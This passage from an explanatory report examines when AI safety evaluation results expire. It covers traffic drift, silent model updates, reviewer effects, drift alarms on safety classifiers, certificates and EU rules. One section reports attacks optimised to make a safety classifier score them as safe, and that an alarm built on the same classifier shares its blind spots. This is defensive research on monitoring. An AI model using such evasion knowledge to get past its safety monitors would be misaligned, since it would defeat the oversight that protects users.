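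To see why jumps matter, suppose reliability changes only in jumps of 0.34, up or down, with a 1-in-16 chance of a jump each week. The weekly variance is 0.34²/16 = 0.0072, almost the same as in the study. After five weeks, the chance that reliability has moved by more than 0.20 is a little over a quarter, compared with 29% for a random walk with the same variance. But in the first week, the chance is 6% with jumps and only 2% with a random walk. The random-walk model therefore makes a fresh result look safer than it is. It also makes an old result look worse than it is in the many cases where no jump has happened.

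### Why the figure does not carry over to rare harms

A different agent would have a different q, and even in the same agent, a quality index may move differently from serious failures. Around the April 12 release, the index rose by 0.20, but the share of interviews with a critical failure also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. Part of the rise in failures may come from a fault in the recording system. Nearly three quarters of the critical failures were mismatches between sound and picture, which have little in common with safety failures such as helping an attacker or giving bad advice in a crisis.

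Rare harms also need far more data. At the running example's rate of 10.95 failures per 100,000 conversations, 2,611 interviews would be too few to estimate weekly changes, because they would contain 0.29 failures on average and have a 75% chance of containing none.

The horizon formula still works for rare failures if the operator has enough traffic. Suppose the failure rate moves each week by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 per 100,000, and a change of 5 per 100,000 matters. A test on a million conversations then has a horizon of about 24 weeks, and a test on 100,000 has a horizon of 14 weeks. With fewer than about 44,000 conversations, the standard error alone exceeds 5 per 100,000, so the horizon is zero. These horizons assume small, regular moves, and one day of alarming news could invalidate them.

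### When the reviewers change

In the interview study, a new reviewer hid nearly all of the agent's improvement. Reviewer A scored every batch. Reviewer B joined on May 21 and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. Zhang and Esposito split a change in the average score into three parts:

change in average score = change in θ + change in each reviewer's share × that reviewer's severity, summed over reviewers + sampling noise

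Reviewer B scored none of the May 9 batch and 43% of the August 10 batch, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. Over the same period the adjusted index rose by 0.48, so the raw average rose by only 0.13 (the figures are rounded). Over the whole study the raw scores showed almost no trend.

Adding a constant to reviewer B's scores would not have fixed this. B was much stricter than A about delays, where a reviewer has to judge how long is too long, but similarly strict about whether the video froze. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A in the same batches. The gap on the overall index also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90, so even the adjusted path is approximate.

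The adjustment was possible because some batches were scored by more than one reviewer, which showed how differently the reviewers scored. Some reviewers also scored more than one batch, and the change in a reviewer's scores between batches shows how the agent changed if the reviewer's standards stay the same. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, close to the adjusted trend of 0.102.

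Overlap does not help if all reviewers become stricter together. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Visitors write their own questions, so harder questions could also explain the rise, but it appeared at every difficulty level the researchers examined. Having current reviewers regrade a fixed set of old answers, as Li did with judge models, would separate the effect of stricter reviewers from that of harder questions.

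### Silent changes to the served model

Even with perfectly consistent reviewers, q would measure more than drift. Zhang and Esposito name three possible sources of the movement that the change log did not explain:

- The candidates changed. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's.
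- The company may have changed settings or prompts that it keeps outside its code repository.
- The vendor of the underlying language model may have updated it without changing its name.

The first is drift and the other two are behaviour changes. The study could not separate the three because the recordings carried no information about the job or the candidate. An operator who only wants to know when to test again doesn't need to tell them apart, because any of them can make a result obsolete. But the remedy depends on which one occurred, and so does whether the finding applies to anyone else.

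*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and is not publicly disclosed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the model name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published those changes, but a customer who relied on the name alone would not have noticed them.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 review of documentation from seven model developers and six hosting companies, found that none of them provided a full link between the published safety evaluation and the served system. The review also included 30 days of probes of a deployed system, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The probes showed that behaviour can vary over time and between languages and hosting arrangements, but they could not show what caused the differences without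 a public link to a specific evaluated version.

It is technically possible to let evaluators check that a deployed model has not changed. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the hosting company Replicate does this by labeling each deployed version with a hash, a code computed from its contents. But they also found that six of nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, which discourages outsiders from checking for themselves.

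Public data give a rough idea of how often served models change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to other software. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first pieces of its answer. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an average endpoint has about an 8% chance of changing in any five weeks. The rate ranged from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks.

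These figures could be too low or too high. Chauvin and colleagues flagged only large shifts, so they probably missed small updates, and they had no confirmed record of changes to check against. Their method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. At about 14 cents per endpoint per year, it is a good way to detect changes, but a safety evaluation is still needed to find out whether a change matters.

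Providers' own labels are a worse signal of when to retest. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 instances of the "system fingerprint", a code OpenAI uses to identify the server configuration behind an answer. They sent the same prompt with the same settings for two months. Even the most stable of the six model names returned 37 different codes, although it was a dated version, which customers expect to stay fixed. The codes show that something in the configuration varied, but an operator who retested at every new code would be testing almost constantly, and the data don't show that the answers became more or less safe.

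### Separating drift from behaviour change

Evaluators can use two kinds of repeated test to tell whether results changed because the system behaves differently or because user traffic drifted. They can isolate changes in behaviour by running a fixed set of prompts through the deployed system at different times. To isolate the effect of drift, they can run fresh traffic through a frozen model. The same grader has to score all the answers.

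A fixed-prompt test of OpenAI's free version of ChatGPT gave a result that was out of date after 22 days, for reasons unrelated to traffic drift. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) compares OpenAI's published results for the October 7 and October 29 versions of GPT-6 Luna. On the same mental health test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the newer version.

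An evaluation that uses a fixed set of prompts needs several answers to each one. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of prompts on which two successive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. But a system that fails on a prompt 30% of the time will produce different outcomes on two runs 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even if the system hasn't changed. Comparing failure rates over many runs avoids this problem.

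Fixed prompts also miss any change that they do not trigger. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a set of short, uninterrupted tasks would not have revealed it. A change to the default amount of reasoning overlapped with the bug, and a change to the system prompt followed. Each of the three affected different users at different times. Anthropic says that users' reports were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback and that its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

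The frozen-model test requires the developer to preserve the system prompt, safety filters and sampling settings as well as the model's weights, because they all affect the failure rate. Williams and colleagues came close to this test when they replayed two periods of ChatGPT traffic through GPT-5.4. Outsiders usually can't freeze a commercial system. They can run an openly published model on their own computers and measure how drift affects its failure rate, but that rate may be quite different from the commercial system's.

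*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. The old version has to answer the fresh prompts too, because the new version's failures on them could come from the update or from the change in prompts. A complete comparison therefore has four results, one for each version on each set. The table gives them, in failures per 100,000 conversations, for two cases. In the first, the sensitive share of traffic rises from 5% to 10% while failures on sensitive conversations rise from 200 to 399 per 100,000. The second is the earlier example in which a developer blocks one attack method and the attackers switch to another.

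| Case | Old system, old traffic | New system, old traffic | Old system, new traffic | New system, new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roughly double | 10.95 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 40.8 |
| Attackers switch methods | 47 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

In the first case, each change alone adds 9.95 failures, but together they add 29.85. The extra 9.95 comes from the two changes acting together, because the system got worse on exactly the conversations that became more common. Ratios are easier to interpret here because each change roughly doubles the failure rate, whichever comes first.

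In the second case, drift raises the new system's failures, as in the earlier example, but lowers the old system's from 47 to 20, because the attackers have given up the method that worked best against it. A developer who froze only the old system would conclude that the traffic had become safer, so the frozen model has to be the version the safety claim is about.

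## Using newer traffic to renew or withdraw a claim

Once later traffic arrives, an operator can grade some of the new conversations to estimate the current failure rate, or watch for signs that prompts no longer resemble the tested ones. It also needs a rule for when the old claim expires.

### Choosing how far back to look

The simplest estimate of the current failure rate is an average over the last few weeks of graded conversations. A longer window reduces sampling noise but includes more outdated traffic. An operator can use the bound for slowly drifting rates to choose the window length only if they know how far the rate can move in a week. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method for choosing the window from the data instead.

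Suppose there are t weeks of graded conversations, and δ is the accepted chance of error. For each window length k, from the latest week alone up to all t weeks, the method works as follows:

1. Compute μ_k, the share of failures among all B_k conversations graded in the last k weeks.
2. Compute a noise margin ψ_k = v_k √(2L/B_k) + 8L/(3(B_k − 1)). Here v_k is the standard deviation of the outcomes (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and L = ln(6t/δ).
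3. Estimate the bias φ_k from outdated weeks. To do this, take the difference between μ_k and the average of each shorter window, and subtract both windows' noise margins. φ_k is the largest result, or zero if none is positive.
4. Pick the window with the smallest φ_k + ψ_k and report its average.

The third step works because noise alone rarely makes two windows differ by more than their combined margins. A larger difference probably comes from older weeks that no longer match current traffic.

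If the sensitive share in the running example doubled after the first of three weeks, the weekly failure rates would be 10.95, 20.9 and 20.9 per 100,000. The table shows the calculation for δ = 0.05 and two sample sizes, assuming that the measured rates equal the true ones.

| Window | Average rate | Noise margin, 1 million graded a week | Bias + noise | Noise margin, 10 million graded a week | Bias + noise |
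|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 20.9 | 6.53 | 6.53 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Last two weeks | 20.9 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| All three weeks | 17.6 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

With 10 million conversations a week, the method drops the outdated week and reports the correct rate. With one million, it fails to detect the bias, keeps all three weeks and reports 17.6, which is 3.3 too low. It needs about 5.4 million conversations a week to report the correct rate in this example.

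An ordinary test would have detected the change much sooner. With one million conversations a week, the first two weeks differ by more than five standard errors. The method is slower because its margins must hold for every window at once and for any outcomes between 0 and 1, not only for rare failures.

Its guarantee is relative to the best possible choice of window. Each window is scored by adding the noise margin to the largest gap between the current rate and the rate in any week of the window. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the reported rate is at most three times the lowest score. In the example with one million conversations, the two-week window has the lowest score, 4.29, so the error is at most 12.9 per 100,000.

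The operator can't calculate that limit, because it depends on the true rates in past weeks. Only the latest week is certain to have no bias, so the limit the operator can calculate is 3 × 6.53 = 19.6. Using the latest week alone is simpler and guarantees an error of at most 6.53, which is a better guarantee for certifying a rare failure rate.

The adaptive window is more useful when each week supplies little data and the pattern of change is unknown. Han and colleagues prove that, after a sudden change, its error is comparable to that of averaging all the data since the change, even though the method doesn't require knowing when the change happened. It needs only the number of conversations graded and the number of failures found each week, so an operator can delete the conversations. Like the wavelet method, it estimates the present failure rate, and predicting next week's rate requires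 a further assumption about drift.

### Alarms that need no failure labels

Software can compare recent prompts with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they differ, without waiting for anyone to grade the answers. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such alarms on four safety classifiers, models that score each prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

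The alarm looks only at the scores:

1. Store the first 100 or 200 scores as a fixed reference.
2. Keep a sliding window of the same number of recent scores.
3. For every possible cutoff, compare the share of scores below it in the window with the share in the reference. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic.
4. Raise an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. Leong ran 50 streams without any change, noted the highest value in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.

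Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, real jailbreaks or attack prompts with computer-optimised endings. Each combination of four classifiers, five sources and two window lengths was repeated 20 times, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without the change raised no alarm.

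By this standard, 86.8% of runs succeeded. Every changed stream set off an alarm at some point, so the other runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. With the shorter window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change. The delay depended on the classifier as well as the source. For paraphrased requests, it was 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 with the much larger ShieldGemma. For the optimised attacks, the delay was shorter with ShieldGemma.

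These tests were much easier than real traffic because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones at a single point. When Leong phased in paraphrased requests over 200 prompts, DeBERTa's delay grew to 210 prompts and the alarm missed one stream in ten.

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. They occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. A million prompts contain 2,000 streams of 500 prompts each, so even a 2% rate would produce about 40 false alarms.

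### Harmless drift and rare dangers

Harmless changes in traffic can set off false alarms. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing, computer code and longer conversations. On this mixture, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%, but only for that mixture. If a new feature later attracts more novelists, the operator will have to recalibrate.

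The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is more dangerous. In simulations where harmful prompts made up a constant share of the new traffic, the KS alarm detected the change in 80% of streams only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. However, its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic rose to 100% in one run and barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

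Attacks in real traffic may be far rarer than 4%. If their share rose from 10 to 100 per 100,000 prompts and half of them succeeded, failures would rise from 5 to 50 per 100,000. The distribution of scores would change by at most 0.0009, and a KS test would need more than four million prompts in each window for a difference that small to be statistically significant.

Counting only flagged prompts would be far more sensitive, but only to attacks that the classifier recognises. If the classifier flags every attack and 0.1% of harmless prompts, the number of flags per 100,000 prompts rises from about 110 to about 200, a difference of five standard errors.

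An alarm based on a classifier's scores shares that classifier's blind spots. Leong tested this with 22 attacks optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe. The alarm based on DeBERTa's scores caught them in 2 of 40 runs, while the alarm based on scores from Llama Guard, a classifier the attacks did not target, caught them in 14 of 40. Twenty-two attacks are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

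Hinder and colleagues call the link between a model's loss (a measure of its errors) and real drift "rather vague", because it depends on the type of model and the exact setting. They conclude that monitoring the loss is not a suitable way to detect drift in general. The failure rate in a safety claim is itself a kind of loss, so the vague link also means that a drift alarm cannot replace measuring that rate.

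After an alarm, it is therefore sensible to grade a fresh sample before deciding whether to renew or withdraw the claim. Suppose the claim is that the system fails in fewer than 20 of every 100,000 conversations. If 11 of 100,000 newly graded conversations are failures, the upper limit of an exact 95% confidence interval is 19.7 per 100,000, just low enough to renew the claim. Regular tests are still needed when there is no alarm, because the most harmful changes may be too rare to trigger one.

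### Adjusting a classifier after an alarm

An operator can also try to adjust a safety classifier automatically while it waits for labels. Leong tested this with conformal prediction, a method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of plausible answers. For a classifier that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, the basic version works like this:

1. Take prompts with known labels and record how poorly the classifier scored the correct label of each. If it gave the correct label a probability of 0.7, the error score is 0.3.
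2. Find the cutoff that about 90% of these error scores do not exceed. With 300 prompts, it is the 271st smallest score.
3. For a new prompt, accept every label whose error score would be at or below the cutoff.
4. If exactly one label passes, use it. If both or neither pass, abstain, for example by sending the prompt to a human reviewer.

If the new prompts are exchangeable with the labelled ones, the accepted set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. Drift breaks this condition. The usual correction weights each labelled prompt by the density ratio between new and old prompts, so that prompts resembling the new traffic count more. The true ratios are unknown, so Leong estimated them by training a second model to tell old prompts from new ones.

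The repair failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. Their internal representations of a prompt contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, enough for the second model to separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. It therefore scored every labelled prompt as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight, which cancelled the adjustment. The effective sample size, a common check on such weights, was at its maximum of 300, which is normally a good sign.

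For Llama Guard, the share of sets containing the correct label fell from 89% to 54% when real jailbreaks arrived, and reweighting raised it by only two percentage points. Compressing each representation to 32 numbers before comparing old and new prompts raised the share to 88.5%, but compressing to 128 numbers failed to restore it.

Even if the second model separates the two sets of prompts perfectly, the traffic may not have changed. When Leong randomly split one unchanged set of prompts in half, the model told the halves apart with 94% accuracy on its training data but did little better than chance on prompts it had not seen. Testing the model on held-out prompts would reveal this error.

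The recovery figures may be unreliable because all the labelled prompts were harmless and all the later ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the prompts. Leong also used approximations that void the method's formal guarantee. Even a perfect adjustment would only keep the classifier's error rate near 10%. The method can help a safety filter handle new traffic, but that error rate is too high to renew a claim about 11 failures in 100,000 conversations.

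### Certificates that the operator keeps rechecking

An operator who renews a claim every week has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose each weekly check has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system whose failure rate is too high. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance in a year is 93%.

E-values avoid this problem because the evidence they accumulate stays valid however often someone checks it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies them to robots that must keep clear of obstacles. The test is designed to reject the hypothesis that the risk of a particular error is at least α throughout.

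The evidence starts at 1. In one example, α is 10%, and each step without an error multiplies the evidence by 1.05, while each error multiplies it by 0.55. The test issues a certificate once the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no errors. If the risk is 10% or more at every step, the evidence is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

The same test works for graded conversations, but it needs many of them when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 10.95 per 100,000, certifying that it is below 15 per 100,000 takes about half a million graded conversations on average, even with the best multipliers.

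The certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some moment during the test, without identifying the moment. To use it later, Trakas and colleagues add a bound d on how much the risk may have risen since any moment of the test. If the highest acceptable risk is α₀, the certificate counts only while

α + d ≤ α₀

The controller keeps every certificate but rechecks this condition at each step with the current d. New tests start at regular intervals and share the permitted chance of error. If no certificate qualifies, the robot uses a safety margin its designers know is sufficient.

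Suppose a test of user traffic certified a rate below 15 per 100,000, the limit is 20, and the rate can rise by at most 1 per week. The certificate is then valid until five weeks after the test began. A bound based on how far conditions have changed, as in the robot study, could also make an old certificate usable again. For example, a test from the last school term might count again when the next term begins, if the mix of prompts returns to what it was.

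How much the certificates help depends on how tight the drift bound d is. In simulated mazes with one set of test parameters, a controller with a loose bound used on average 97% of the fallback margin, so its certificates hardly helped. A controller with the tightest bound used 52%. Both controllers kept the risk below the limit at every step of every run. Two existing methods that control only the long-run average let the risk exceed the limit at some point in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs.

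Trakas and colleagues derive their bounds from the robot's movements, the shape of the obstacles and an assumed limit on changes in the disturbances. Operators have no comparable physical model to bound what users may ask next week, so they would have to estimate d from past traffic.

### Giving each result an expiry date

Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes what can happen when nobody rechecks a certificate that remains in force. The review covers evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and routers. A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. After certification, the vendor issues security patches and administrators change settings, for example by enabling an encryption method that an older device needs to connect. Each change may be reasonable, but the product can leave the certified configuration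 without warning.

Patel writes that watching for this drift is "nobody's job", because buyers treat a certificate from the time of purchase as if it described the product in use. An operator may even have to choose between keeping a known vulnerability and installing a patch that replaces the certified version. The review is qualitative and draws partly on one evaluator's experience from 2019 to 2021, so it does not show how common these failures are. These failures also involve changes to products, whereas user traffic can drift with even less notice because no administrator has to change anything.

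Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a register that assigns this job to someone. Each entry names the claim that a test result supports, the owner, the tested configuration and operating conditions, a review date, an optional expiry date and the events that require a new test. It also lists the components on which the result depends and how strongly. When one of them changes, the default response depends on the size of the change:

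| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A claim whose evidence becomes invalid returns to "unresolved". Evidence that needs a retest can support the system's existing use until a deadline, but not an expansion. Permission to run the system cannot outlast the evidence behind it. Srivastava presents these defaults as illustrations, and nobody has yet tested whether such a register improves decisions.

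The register has two gaps in how it handles drift. Its list of components includes models, prompts, tools, data and monitoring settings, but not the mix of requests that users send. It also has no rule for small changes that add up. If the share of sensitive requests grows by half a percentage point a week, each week's change might count as a patch and trigger at most a review, even though the failure rate would nearly double in ten weeks.

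An operator could close both gaps by adding traffic as a component and always comparing it with the tested traffic rather than with last week's. The claim determines the trigger. If the limit is 20 failures per 100,000 and the test found 10.95, with a 95% interval reaching 13.0, the density-ratio bound supports the claim as long as no kind of prompt has become more than 20/13, or about 1.5, times as common. The operator would need to run a new test at once if the traffic included any kind of conversation that the test did not cover.

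### What the law and company frameworks require

In the European Union, a change in use can already be a reason to reassess a model, although the explicit rule is in a voluntary code. This is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why each model's systemic risks are acceptable.

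Under Measure 7.6 of the chapter, signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. One listed example is that the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially". Changes to the model's capabilities and tendencies are listed separately, so a material change in use is enough to require an update even if the model stays the same. Measure 1.2 then requires a full assessment of the systemic risks, though signatories need not repeat parts that still apply.

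The trigger works only if the developer notices the change. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they may skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A change in traffic alone would therefore not require the regular update. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release and suggests privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs as one method, but developers can choose their methods.

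Measure 7.6 does not define how large a change must be to count as material. A developer can settle this in advance, because Measure 7.2 requires the report to state foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. One such condition could be that certain kinds of request grow by more than a set factor, like the 1.5 above. If that happened, the developer would have to update the report.

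When a developer deliberately changes a model and that change requires an update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. When the model's use changes, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it to finish the assessment, and the model can stay in service during that time. The chapter covers only systemic risks, so a rise in ordinary harassment or sexual content would not necessarily require an update.

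The AI Act is less specific. According to the research centre CSET, it requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET's summary does not include a change in use as a trigger for these duties. Regulators presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act. Other developers can show compliance in different ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

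The Code also requires each signatory to have a safety framework, which describes how the company manages risks and must define trigger points for lighter evaluations between the full ones. The Code's examples of triggers are time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used per answer, and the tools and permissions available to the model. User access concerns who can use the model, not what they ask of it, but a developer may add changes in traffic as a trigger. At least once a year, signatories must also check whether the framework still suits how people use their models now and are likely to use them over the next 12 months.

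METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company could write these duties into its own rules. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted it for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and included a part on updating model reports. The Code requires its signatories to respond to a material change in use, whether or not their own frameworks list it as a trigger.
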